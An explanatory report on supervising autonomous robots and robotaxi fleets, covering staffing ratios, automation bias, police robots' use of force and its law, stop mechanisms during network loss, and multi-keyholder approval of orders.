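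Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, and six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Waymo wrote that its agents answer requests from the cars, usually within seconds, but don't watch them, and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies. At 400,000 paid trips a week, the 70 agents have less than two minutes for each trip, even if they never take a break. A security supervisor who must also notice what the robots have missed could supervise far fewer than 43 robots.

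*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so nobody outside these companies can calculate their fan-out. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that the figures change too quickly to be useful and that companies measure them differently. Those are real difficulties, but they don't justify publishing nothing. A town could reasonably refuse to buy robots from a supplier that won't disclose neglect and interaction times.

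The calls that still reach remote staff may also get harder as the vehicles improve. Motional, another of the seven companies, told Markey that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with 6 per cent now. If the easy calls disappear first, the average call could get longer, and fan-out would rise more slowly than the number of calls falls.

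According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are, and when they get too many calls it can take robotaxis out of service, add staff or pass work to another centre. The example town could similarly park its cleaning robots when its patrol robots need more attention.

Adams says delivery companies want one person to be responsible for 100 or more drones, though American rules currently limit this.

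### When approval stops being a decision

A supervisor can answer every request on time without exercising any judgement. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers did a simulated flying task, and some used a computer aid that was very reliable but imperfect. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than those without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right.

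People also lose attention when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it made an occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Driverless-vehicle companies set very different working patterns for their remote staff. May Mobility gives them a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Aurora's staff respond to calls from trucks, which is probably less tedious than Mackworth's task.

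Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

Suppose a supervisor in the example town has to approve every recorded warning before a patrol robot plays it, and gets 300 requests an hour. That leaves 12 seconds for each. If one request in a hundred is wrong, perhaps because the "intruder" is a shopkeeper locking up, the supervisor will see 24 wrong requests in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who misses 30 per cent of them will approve warnings to about seven innocent people.

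A supervisor who approved everything without looking would make the right choice 99 per cent of the time, and would work faster than one who checked. Managers who measured only speed and overall accuracy might rate this person the best on the team. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, so the value of the scores depends on how many difficult cases its reviewers check.

Requiring approval only for unusual actions would reduce the number of requests, but for all other actions the supervisor would be "on the loop", able to intervene but not asked to approve. A supervisor with 11 robots will usually be busy with another one when the ten seconds for cancelling a robot's warning start, but the town can still describe that robot as supervised.

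Human checking can still help. The supervisor in the underground contest caught errors that the robots had missed, though with only a small team of them to watch. But neither adding a person nor having the machine check that person guarantees a safe result. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

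### Meaningful human control

Supporters of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, want to rule out approval that involves no judgement. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people should make all moral decisions, which it defines as those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. The people who decide need enough time, enough information and an understanding of the situation. Whether the law requires a human decision before a robot uses force is a separate question.

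A person can make decisions before the machine has to carry them out. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control and distinguish it from real-time control. In their example, before a drone takes off, a commander forbids it to fly low over civilians. In the town, the council could decide that patrol robots must never follow anyone home. It could debate the rule for weeks, while a supervisor would have only seconds to decide. But the council can't foresee every case, such as a lost child whom a robot should follow home.

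The researchers tested their approach with a simulated, unarmed dog-shaped robot, similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot but with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five robots searched for victims and possible attackers. A week later the soldiers discussed which values mattered in such a mission.

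Several soldiers wanted meaningful control without having to approve many of the robot's actions, because that would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers therefore required the next design to limit communication and to show where the robot was and what it was doing. They suggested prior control as one way to reduce the number of approvals.

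This was an early design exercise, useful for finding problems but too small to show that any design gives people meaningful control. It didn't compare designs. It also relied on how much control the soldiers felt they had, and someone with strong automation bias might feel completely in control while approving every mistake.

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to test. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept much of this. They note that an inspector can detect a banned chemical, but detecting meaningful human control is "far from straightforward" because it depends on the people, the machine and the situation together. They also find no clear distinction between carrying out a human decision and making a new one. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose is carrying out a human decision, but a vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat is harder to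 categorise. Patrol robots raise the same difficulty when their orders are as vague as "keep the square orderly".

The objection is a good reason not to use the phrase alone in a law or contract, since almost any supplier could claim to comply. The underlying conditions are less open to this objection, because a town can measure whether supervisors have enough time and whether they notice mistakes.

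### Measuring whether supervisors decide

The easiest measure is time per decision, which the control software can record. If a request comes with a ten-second video and the supervisor usually approves it after two seconds, the supervisor usually isn't watching all of it. A longer time is less informative, because the supervisor could be thinking carefully or doing something else.

The share of requests a supervisor refuses also helps, but it is ambiguous by itself. A supervisor who refuses none of 2,000 requests may be inattentive, or the robots may have made no mistakes. To find out which, the town could add test requests that it knows are wrong, without letting any robot act on them. If a supervisor catches all 30 tests, the true miss rate is probably below 10 per cent. At three tests an hour, this would take ten hours. The tests might also make supervisors more alert, since wrong requests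 would no longer be so rare.

A second person could review a sample of real requests without seeing the robot's recommendation or the supervisor's answer. If the second reviewer refuses far more of them than the supervisor did, the supervisor may be relying too much on the robot. For actions that go ahead unless someone cancels, the town should record how often the supervisor had opened the alert before the robot acted. It should report the longest waits as well as the average, because long waits during a power cut would not show up in the average.

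The town could set its ratio better with these measurements than with the formula alone. It could start with five robots per supervisor and add one at a time, testing on some busy nights and during a staged power cut. When supervisors began to miss more of the test requests, or robots waited too long, the town would have exceeded its real fan-out, even if the supervisors still felt they were coping.

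## Who may order a robot to use force

A supervisor's mistaken approval does more harm when the robot uses tear gas, which may put an innocent person in hospital, than when it plays a recorded warning, which embarrasses them. Most of the law on who may order force dates from before robots could use it, so it was written for cases where the officer who decides to use force is close to the person it will hurt.

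### From a warning to a weapon

A robot can pressure people just by being present or by playing a warning. Hangzhou's traffic robots do only this, since they have no gun and no power to arrest anyone, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24.

Robots can also block someone's path. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, describes a case in Hyannis, Massachusetts, in which a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The state police used Spot to corner him and later used tear gas. A person cornered by a robot can't leave, and a court might reasonably call that a detention.

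Other robots are designed to restrain people. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the Chinese company NEXWISE demonstrated a robot dog that fires a net over a person from five to ten metres away. According to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), the robot identifies the target, a person controls the launcher remotely, and guards deal with the person caught. The company suggests using it at banks, schools and hospitals.

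Gas, smoke and noise are the next level of force. Kelly reports that the American immigration enforcement agency recently spent about $78,000 on a robot that can release smoke bombs. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. Guns and explosives are the most extreme level. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, has demonstrated one with a firearm.

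These steps are not strictly in order of harm. A person caught in a net while running can fall and hit their head, and an unarmed 190 kg patrol robot like the K5 could crush a foot. A rule that covers only armed robots will therefore miss some of the ways robots can hurt people.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Lubbock

American police first used a robot to kill someone in July 2016. A gunman in Dallas had shot dead five officers. After negotiations broke down, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to the gunman and detonated the explosives. The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

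The Dallas police robot made none of the decisions, so in law the killing resembled a police sniper's shot. But a sniper has training, written rules on when to fire, and a rifle that the department chose for that purpose, whereas the Dallas police improvised their weapon during the standoff.

In 2022, police in San Francisco and Oakland sought advance permission to use robots to kill. Oakland's police soon dropped the idea. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let robots kill as a last resort when lives were in imminent danger, but only on the order of a few senior officers. The board reversed itself a week later after a public backlash. The policy was alarming, but it specified who could authorise a killing, and Dallas had no policy that did so in 2016.

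The third case, in Lubbock, Texas, involved less force but more than one kind. In September 2024, officers went to a hotel to detain Felix Delarosa, who was wanted for a parole violation. According to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024), Delarosa locked himself in his room and fired several shots at them, and a police sniper shot and wounded him. He was still armed, so the police sent a bomb-disposal robot to his window.

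Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot. The operator shook it off and released tear gas into the room. When Delarosa crawled out through the broken window several minutes later, the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. A police tactical team then took him to an ambulance, as The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* describes. (KFI's account has the robot dodging bullets, but bomb-disposal robots are slow, so it is likelier that Delarosa missed.)

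The police ended the Lubbock standoff in under two hours without killing anyone, which makes it a fairly good case for using robots. But the operator used the weight of a bomb-disposal robot to hold a man down, which also shows how easily an operator can find a new use for a robot.

### When the officer is somewhere else

American courts judge police use of force by whether it would have seemed reasonable to an officer at the scene, and they give heavy weight to immediate danger to that officer or to other people. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police policies and training also assume an officer who is present and may be afraid. An officer can use force in self-defence against a man swinging a metal bar, but if the man swings it at a robot, the police risk losing only equipment.

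Danger to other people can still justify force, whoever operates the robot. In Lubbock, Delarosa had already shot at officers and still had a gun, so he was a threat to everyone near the hotel. His shots at the robot alone would have been a much weaker reason, although a bullet that misses a robot can hit someone behind it. Pinning him is easier to defend if he still had the gun when he came through the window.

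Isaacs and colleagues suggest sorting police rules by purpose before applying them to robots. Rules that limit officers, such as the need for a warrant to search a home, should cover robots too, because an unjustified search does the same harm whoever carries it out. Other rules give officers extra freedom because their work is dangerous. For example, an American officer who stops a suspect may pat them down for weapons, but someone operating a robot from another building doesn't need that protection.

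Supporters of robotic force think the officer's absence is an advantage. An operator who isn't afraid can wait for a negotiator, or hold fire while it is unclear whether an object is a gun. A robot could also carry a Taser close enough to use against an armed person, which officers often can't risk because Tasers work only at short range. Sometimes the robot needs no weapon, as in 2016, when the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.

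The same distance could make force too easy. Isaacs and colleagues warn that an operator may be readier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person face to face. If several people watch the video and decide together, each may feel less responsible, though they might also decide more calmly than one frightened officer. There is little data on these effects because robots are still rarely used to apply force.

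Both sides could be right. Suppose robots reduce the average injury from each use of force by 60 per cent, but police use force three times as often because it has become safer for them. Total injury would then rise by 20 per cent (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). A police department that published only the average injury per incident could still report a 60 per cent reduction.

Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots, and they rule out weapons that choose their own targets. For places that arm robots anyway, they propose stricter rules than those for human officers:

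- Officers would have to try to calm the situation first.
- Lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces deadly force with something milder.
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it followed the guidelines.
- An independent body would review every use in public.

Lubbock would probably meet the second condition, since the police had already used a rifle there. The lock is a good idea, but it would provide meaningful human control only if the supervisor really considered each request.

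### What the rules allow

Federal rules prohibit arming drones, but Isaacs and colleagues found very little regulation of police robots on the ground. California's AB 481, in force since 2022, mainly sets out who must approve them. A police department must publish a policy for its "military equipment", and its governing body, such as a city council, must adopt it in a public meeting before the department buys, borrows or uses the equipment. The term includes remotely piloted ground vehicles, tear gas and armed vehicles of any kind, whether or not they came from the armed forces, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024).

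The council may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians just as safe. Each year the department must report how it used each type of equipment, what it cost, any public complaints and any violations of the policy. The council then votes on whether to renew its approval.

AB 481 doesn't prohibit any particular use of force, so a council could approve a robot with a gun. San Francisco's supervisors briefly accepted a lethal-robot policy that came to them through this process. The law doesn't cover private guards, and state agencies need a written policy but not a council's approval. The words "remotely piloted" fit a bomb-disposal robot better than a patrol robot that steers itself, but a council can add other equipment to the list.

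Californian legislators also tried to ban armed robots outright. AB 2681 passed both chambers with no votes against, but police groups objected at the last minute because it didn't exempt them, according to Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, explaining in his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force to drive armed suspects into the open. Roughly this happened in Lubbock that same month. ACLU California Action (2024), a civil liberties group, called armed robots "unnecessary and dangerous".

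A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would go much further. Making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot would carry a sentence of at least 18 months. Police could still use one to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and could train for these tasks. The bill would also ban using any robot, armed or not, to restrain a person. That ban, in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would apply to people "whether or not acting under color of law", meaning with or without official authority.

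Both things the operator did in Lubbock would probably be crimes under the Massachusetts bill, because it counts tear gas as a weapon and driving a robot on top of someone restrains them. Police couldn't use NEXWISE's net either. It is less clear whether they could corner someone with Spot, as Massachusetts police did to a man in Hyannis, because the bill doesn't define "physically restrain".

The bill is not yet law. The House passed it on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). In July, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, gave it a realistic chance of passing before formal sessions ended on 31 July, but LegiScan listed no further action as of 2 September. The Senate could still pass it in an informal session, where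 one member's objection can block a bill.

The best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, would not help in any of these cases. The directive, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It binds only the Defense Department, so a city police chief has no duty to follow it, even when using a robot that once belonged to the army. Even if it had applied in Dallas, it would probably have changed little, because people chose the target and set off the explosives.

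Neither the European Union nor China appears to have a rule specifically about police robots that use force. The EU's AI Act restricts some police uses of AI, such as live face recognition in public places, but leaves the use of force to other laws. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may kill only when it is "absolutely necessary", for instance to protect someone from violence. The same test applies whether police use a robot or a pistol, and a robot operator who is in no danger could meet it only if someone else were in danger.

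China's national regulations on police weapons give police officers the power to use them. Hangzhou's robots only warn, which is consistent with those regulations.

### A promise not to arm robots

In 2022 six robotics organisations published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Mintz lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics, the group behind the Open-RMF software. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The letter provides for no inspections or penalties, so a signatory that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation.

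The promise also doesn't bind the maker's customers. In Dallas, the police armed an ordinary bomb-disposal robot themselves. And because the promise covers only weapons, it wouldn't stop an operator from pinning someone under an unarmed robot.

Boston Dynamics has supported its promise with some action. One of its lawyers testified for a Massachusetts ban in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). Kelly reports that the company asks police customers how they will use Spot before shipping one, and that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams now use the robot. A ban would also benefit the company commercially by keeping rivals from selling armed robots. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that "you can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company".

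In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the maker of the Taser, rejected a plan for robots armed with Tasers. Axon announced Taser-equipped drones anyway, then paused the work, but has said the idea is still under consideration, according to Isaacs and colleagues. They also cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who expects police to resist any ban on lethal robots once criminals start using them. Isaacs and colleagues find that argument weak unless one armed robot could disable another.

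The security and military robots at the Beijing conference came from companies that had not signed the letter. People's Daily Online lists Unitree among the civilian makers there. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, showed a humanoid it is developing to load missiles onto aircraft, and said that two or three could replace four to six workers. AVIC says each robot can handle up to 15 kg, so three could lift 45 kg, about half the weight of a small air-to-air missile. Loading one would take lifting equipment or much stronger robots.

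There is less evidence that companies showed humanoids for riot control. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) mentions riot-control humanoids, but its summary is AI-generated, and the explanation below it concerns an unrelated incident with a robot shop attendant. People's Daily Online describes one machine for restraining suspects in detail, NEXWISE's robot dog.

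### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a supervisor in the example town orders a patrol robot to block a shop doorway during a burglary. The robot miscalculates the distance, presses a customer against the door frame and breaks two of their ribs. Under American law the customer could sue the supervisor, the town or the robot's maker, but might lose against all of them.

A supervisor who is a police officer could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues explain that, in practice, a court must usually have recognised the right already in a case with nearly identical facts. In their example, a police dog injured a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had barred police from releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the court decided that the earlier case was too different. New robot models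 and features will keep producing such differences.

The customer would also have to show that the supervisor violated the Constitution. Courts generally count force as a seizure only if the police meant to stop the person by that means, and this supervisor meant to block a doorway. If the force was accidental, the customer may have only an ordinary negligence claim, which many states restrict against public bodies.

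The town can't claim qualified immunity, but it has to pay for a constitutional violation only if its own policy or custom caused it. A written policy of the kind AB 481 requires could therefore help victims. If the policy allowed robots to pin people and a robot injured somebody that way, the town could hardly blame a rogue officer. The policy would help the customer in the doorway much less, because it didn't cause the robot to misjudge the distance.

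That leaves the maker, which the customer could accuse of designing an unsafe product. Isaacs and colleagues compare police robots with self-driving cars, where the case against the maker gets stronger as the machine does more of the driving. They mention a proposal to let courts infer from the accident itself, using the robot's recorded data, that the software was faulty. The maker would then have to produce evidence to the contrary. This would work best if someone other than the maker also had a copy of the data.

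Police robots often hurt people because somebody ordered them to. If a supervisor uses a robot to send gas into the wrong hotel room, the robot has worked as designed, so its maker has a good defence. The supervisor might also have a defence if no earlier court case involved a robot and the wrong room.

Someone injured by a private company's robot may find it easier to win compensation. Private guards usually can't claim qualified immunity, and their employer normally has to pay for wrongs they commit in the course of their work. But it can be hard to find out which company was responsible. In the Salem garage, the city hired Daxbot, a Daxbot employee watched the video and a separate contractor supplied the guards. After an injury there, each could have blamed the others. Knightscope now owns a guard company as well as making robots, so a victim would have fewer companies to pursue if the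 customer had bought both services from Knightscope.

The Massachusetts bill would let anyone sue over a banned use of a robot and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. That would help someone in Delarosa's position, but probably not the customer in the doorway, because the ban on restraint applies only to people who "knowingly" use a robot that way. Isaacs and colleagues propose a scheme to compensate victims of police robots outside the courts. The example town could do this itself by promising to pay for any injury its robots cause and then trying to recover the money from the maker or contractor. The council would then have a financial reason to ask how hard the robots can push before buying them.

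## Stopping a fleet, and orders that need several people's approval

A customer pinned in a shop doorway by a robot needs it to back off long before a court decides who should pay. A town can stop a robot with a button on its body, a remote command, a signal the robot must keep receiving to keep moving, a limit on where it may go, or a permission that expires. These methods differ most in what they do when the network is down.

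### Buttons, signals and permissions

A stop button on the robot works without a network. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, requires emergency stops that people can see easily and reach quickly. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or permit protective movements. This matters in the doorway, where a robot that froze would keep pressing. But a burglar can press the button as easily as a guard can, and to stop the example town's whole fleet this way, people would have to find and press 200 buttons.

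Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), and robots that reach the EU market before then fall under a 2006 directive. A 2026 EU law on AI changed some details for machinery but left the essential safety requirements fully in force, according to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body. The regulation would cover a cleaning robot, but it excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military. Its general rules on stop controls don't apply to a mobile machine's travel, which has separate rules on braking and stopping.

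A remote stop can reach every robot at once, but only while messages are getting through. European Union rules let the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine use the supervision system only to start it, stop it or move it to safety, and only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, where it is working. Read literally, this would rule out a single command that stops 200 robots when nobody is watching most of them, though the legislators probably didn't intend that.

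A robot can also be designed to halt when it stops receiving a regular signal, so that a network failure stops it instead of leaving it running out of reach. The regulation requires this of machines that a person drives remotely. It also requires that an autonomous machine be unable to operate when its supervision system is inactive, but does not make clear whether a minute without a connection counts as inactive.

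The length of the wait is a compromise between stopping robots quickly and not stopping them too often. Suppose each of the town's 200 robots loses its signal for more than 2 seconds four times a day, but for more than a minute only once a week. A 2-second limit would cause 800 stops a day, most of them unnecessary. A one-minute limit would cause about 29 a day, but a K5 at top speed could travel 80 metres before it halted.

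Limits on where a robot may go still work during a network failure if the robot stores the map and knows its own position, but a new limit, such as a cordon around a fire, has to reach the robot before it can take effect. Limits can also restrict a fleet without shutting it down. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off American freeways but kept its service running elsewhere, as Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports.

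An expiring permission works like the regular signal, but with a much longer wait. The town might allow patrols until 7 a.m. Unless somebody renewed the permission, each robot would then use its own clock to end its patrol and return to its charger, without needing a message. If intruders blocked every stop command but couldn't renew permissions, a fleet with eight-hour permissions would stop after four hours on average. The robots would have to check renewals themselves, and nobody who can order patrols should be able to reset their clocks.

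A long network failure would also prevent lawful renewals. If all the permissions expired together, the town would lose its entire fleet at once. With staggered permissions, it would lose one robot every 2.4 minutes over the eight hours, and staff would have more time to find another way to renew the permissions.

### Switching off a robot that has to balance

A wheeled robot can cut power to its motors, brake and stay where it is. A robot on two legs stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so if it loses power it falls. If a humanoid of height *L* toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at

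$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7.1 \text{ metres a second}$$

for a height of 1.7 m, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 16 miles an hour. In practice the knees would probably fold, which would make the fall slower but harder to predict, and a child standing nearby could still be badly hurt.

It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before cutting the power. This takes a few seconds and needs a working battery, motors and software, and a problem with any of these may be the reason for the stop. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its moving parts once it has stopped. If the machine has to keep the power on for operational reasons, its control system must monitor and maintain the stop. A humanoid standing still with its motors running would fall under this exception, but it could stay standing only until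 its battery ran out.

ISO, the international standards body, is drafting ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, including four-legged ones. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests that the standard will appear around the middle of 2028. It will cover only workplaces where the public has restricted access or none.

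Existing standards leave much the same gap. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*, but BSI notes that it excludes machines that have to balance. The latest version of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires a safety function for a normal stop as well as an emergency one, according to IBF Solutions. It excludes law enforcement and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO suggests ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. A town that wanted humanoids to patrol its high street would therefore have to ask the maker exactly what happens when somebody presses stop, and preferably ask for a demonstration.

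### Fleets that stalled

Robotaxis provide the best evidence of what happens when many machines stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers.

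Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. If each had sent one request at the same moment and each answer had taken a minute, Waymo's 70 or so remote agents would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, and cars in every other city would have had to wait.

Those 829 cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice each, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning body, report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of cases, and somebody may have had to fetch it in the other 64 or so.

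One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8, presumably because turning away new passengers doesn't remove cars from the road.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. Besides the backlog, some of the cars were blocking one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each car's request separately.

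Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and it says it can bring in more staff during a surge. KQED reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's programme manager for incident response could not say how many staff the company had added. The company also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. During the power cut, the city had sent two such messages about another fire, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. Californian law now requires operators to have a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

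Waymo's cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, this time when dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and blocked traffic themselves (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*), and tow trucks had to remove them. A robot with Spot's 90-minute battery would have much less time to wait for a jam to clear.

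Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan may have lost their connection altogether when they stalled on 31 March 2026. The police reported a "system failure" that affected at least 100 cars and injured nobody, according to Firstpost. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. The cars stopped on main roads, other drivers ran into some of them, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Customer service told one passenger there was a network fault, according to the same report, so a lost connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

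Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the Chinese government stopped issuing new licences for highly automated cars. It resumed issuing them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection themselves instead of relying on remote staff.

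Both Waymo's update and the Chinese draft make cars less dependent on people. That is mostly good for taxis, but it is a drawback in a patrol robot, because a robot that works well without a connection also keeps working when its lawful commanders can't reach it. A town that buys such robots needs expiring permissions more.

### Stop, return or carry on

The Wuhan cars apparently had the simplest lost-link behaviour, which is to stop at once. Robots that lose their link can instead return to their depot or finish what they are doing.

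| Lost-link behaviour | Where it works well | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An empty corridor | Blocks a road, a doorway or an ambulance |
| Return | A short, familiar route | Leaves a post unguarded, or gets stuck with nobody to help |
| Finish the task | Mopping a floor | Carries out an order that somebody has since tried to cancel |

If 5 per cent of the town's 200 robots are crossing a road or standing in a doorway when they are all told to stop immediately, ten will be left in the way. If all 200 return to the depot instead, they may jam its entrance. Waymo avoided this in San Francisco by telling its cars to park first and then bringing them back in waves. Returning is also a poor choice for guard robots that lose radio contact, because a burglar could send them home with a jammer.

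Finishing the task is harmless for a floor cleaner but the worst choice for a patrol robot that is following somebody, because the supervisor may already have realised that this is the wrong person.

A good general rule would be for a robot to get out of the way and then stop. A robot in the road would go to the pavement, and one in a doorway would clear it. A patrol robot should also stop following or blocking anyone as soon as it loses contact. The rule would need exceptions, such as for a robot waiting with an injured person until help arrives.

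### Three keys out of five

A stop limits the damage after a bad order, while threshold approval can prevent some bad orders from taking effect. Under threshold approval, a set number of designated people must approve an order, such as three of five. Each person could sign orders with a secret digital key, and the robots could check the signatures. The robots also need to count the approvals themselves, because if a central server did the counting and then sent an ordinary command, whoever administered the server could skip the count.

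Suppose each of the *n* keyholders is corruptible with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an order needs *k* approvals. The probability that enough of them are corruptible to approve a bad order is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With five keyholders, *p* = 0.1 and a threshold of three, this is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9 per cent. If each keyholder is reachable with probability 0.9, the same formula with *p* = 0.9 gives the chance of reaching enough people to approve a good order.

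| Approvals needed | Chance that the rule can be abused | Chance that enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring all five people to approve makes abuse extremely unlikely, but the town would be unable to approve a good order 41 per cent of the time. Three of five is a sensible compromise on these numbers.

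These numbers are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If each keyholder is corruptible with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chance of abuse under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent. A corrupt keyholder might also refuse a good order. If only honest, reachable keyholders would approve it, a good order would pass about 95 per cent of the time rather than 99.1.

### One person to stop, several to start

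A three-of-five rule would be a bad way to stop a fleet, because the robots would keep moving until a third keyholder approved the order. Three corrupt keyholders could also block the order for as long as they liked by refusing to approve it. If any one keyholder could stop the fleet instead, a single corrupt keyholder could halt every patrol on the night of a burglary. The chance that at least one of the five is corruptible is 41 per cent.

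The town might reasonably accept this risk, because a needless stop is obvious and usually reversible, whereas nobody can undo an injury from a needless use of force. The European Union's rules for a single machine also favour stopping. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and if a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others except for their stop controls.

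The town could reduce the harm from a corrupt stop by letting any two of the other four keyholders lift it. At least two of them would be honest and reachable about 98 per cent of the time. But two corrupt keyholders could also lift a justified stop, and the chance that at least two of the four are corruptible is about 5 per cent. If the town considered that too high, it could require three of the four, but needless stops would then last longer.

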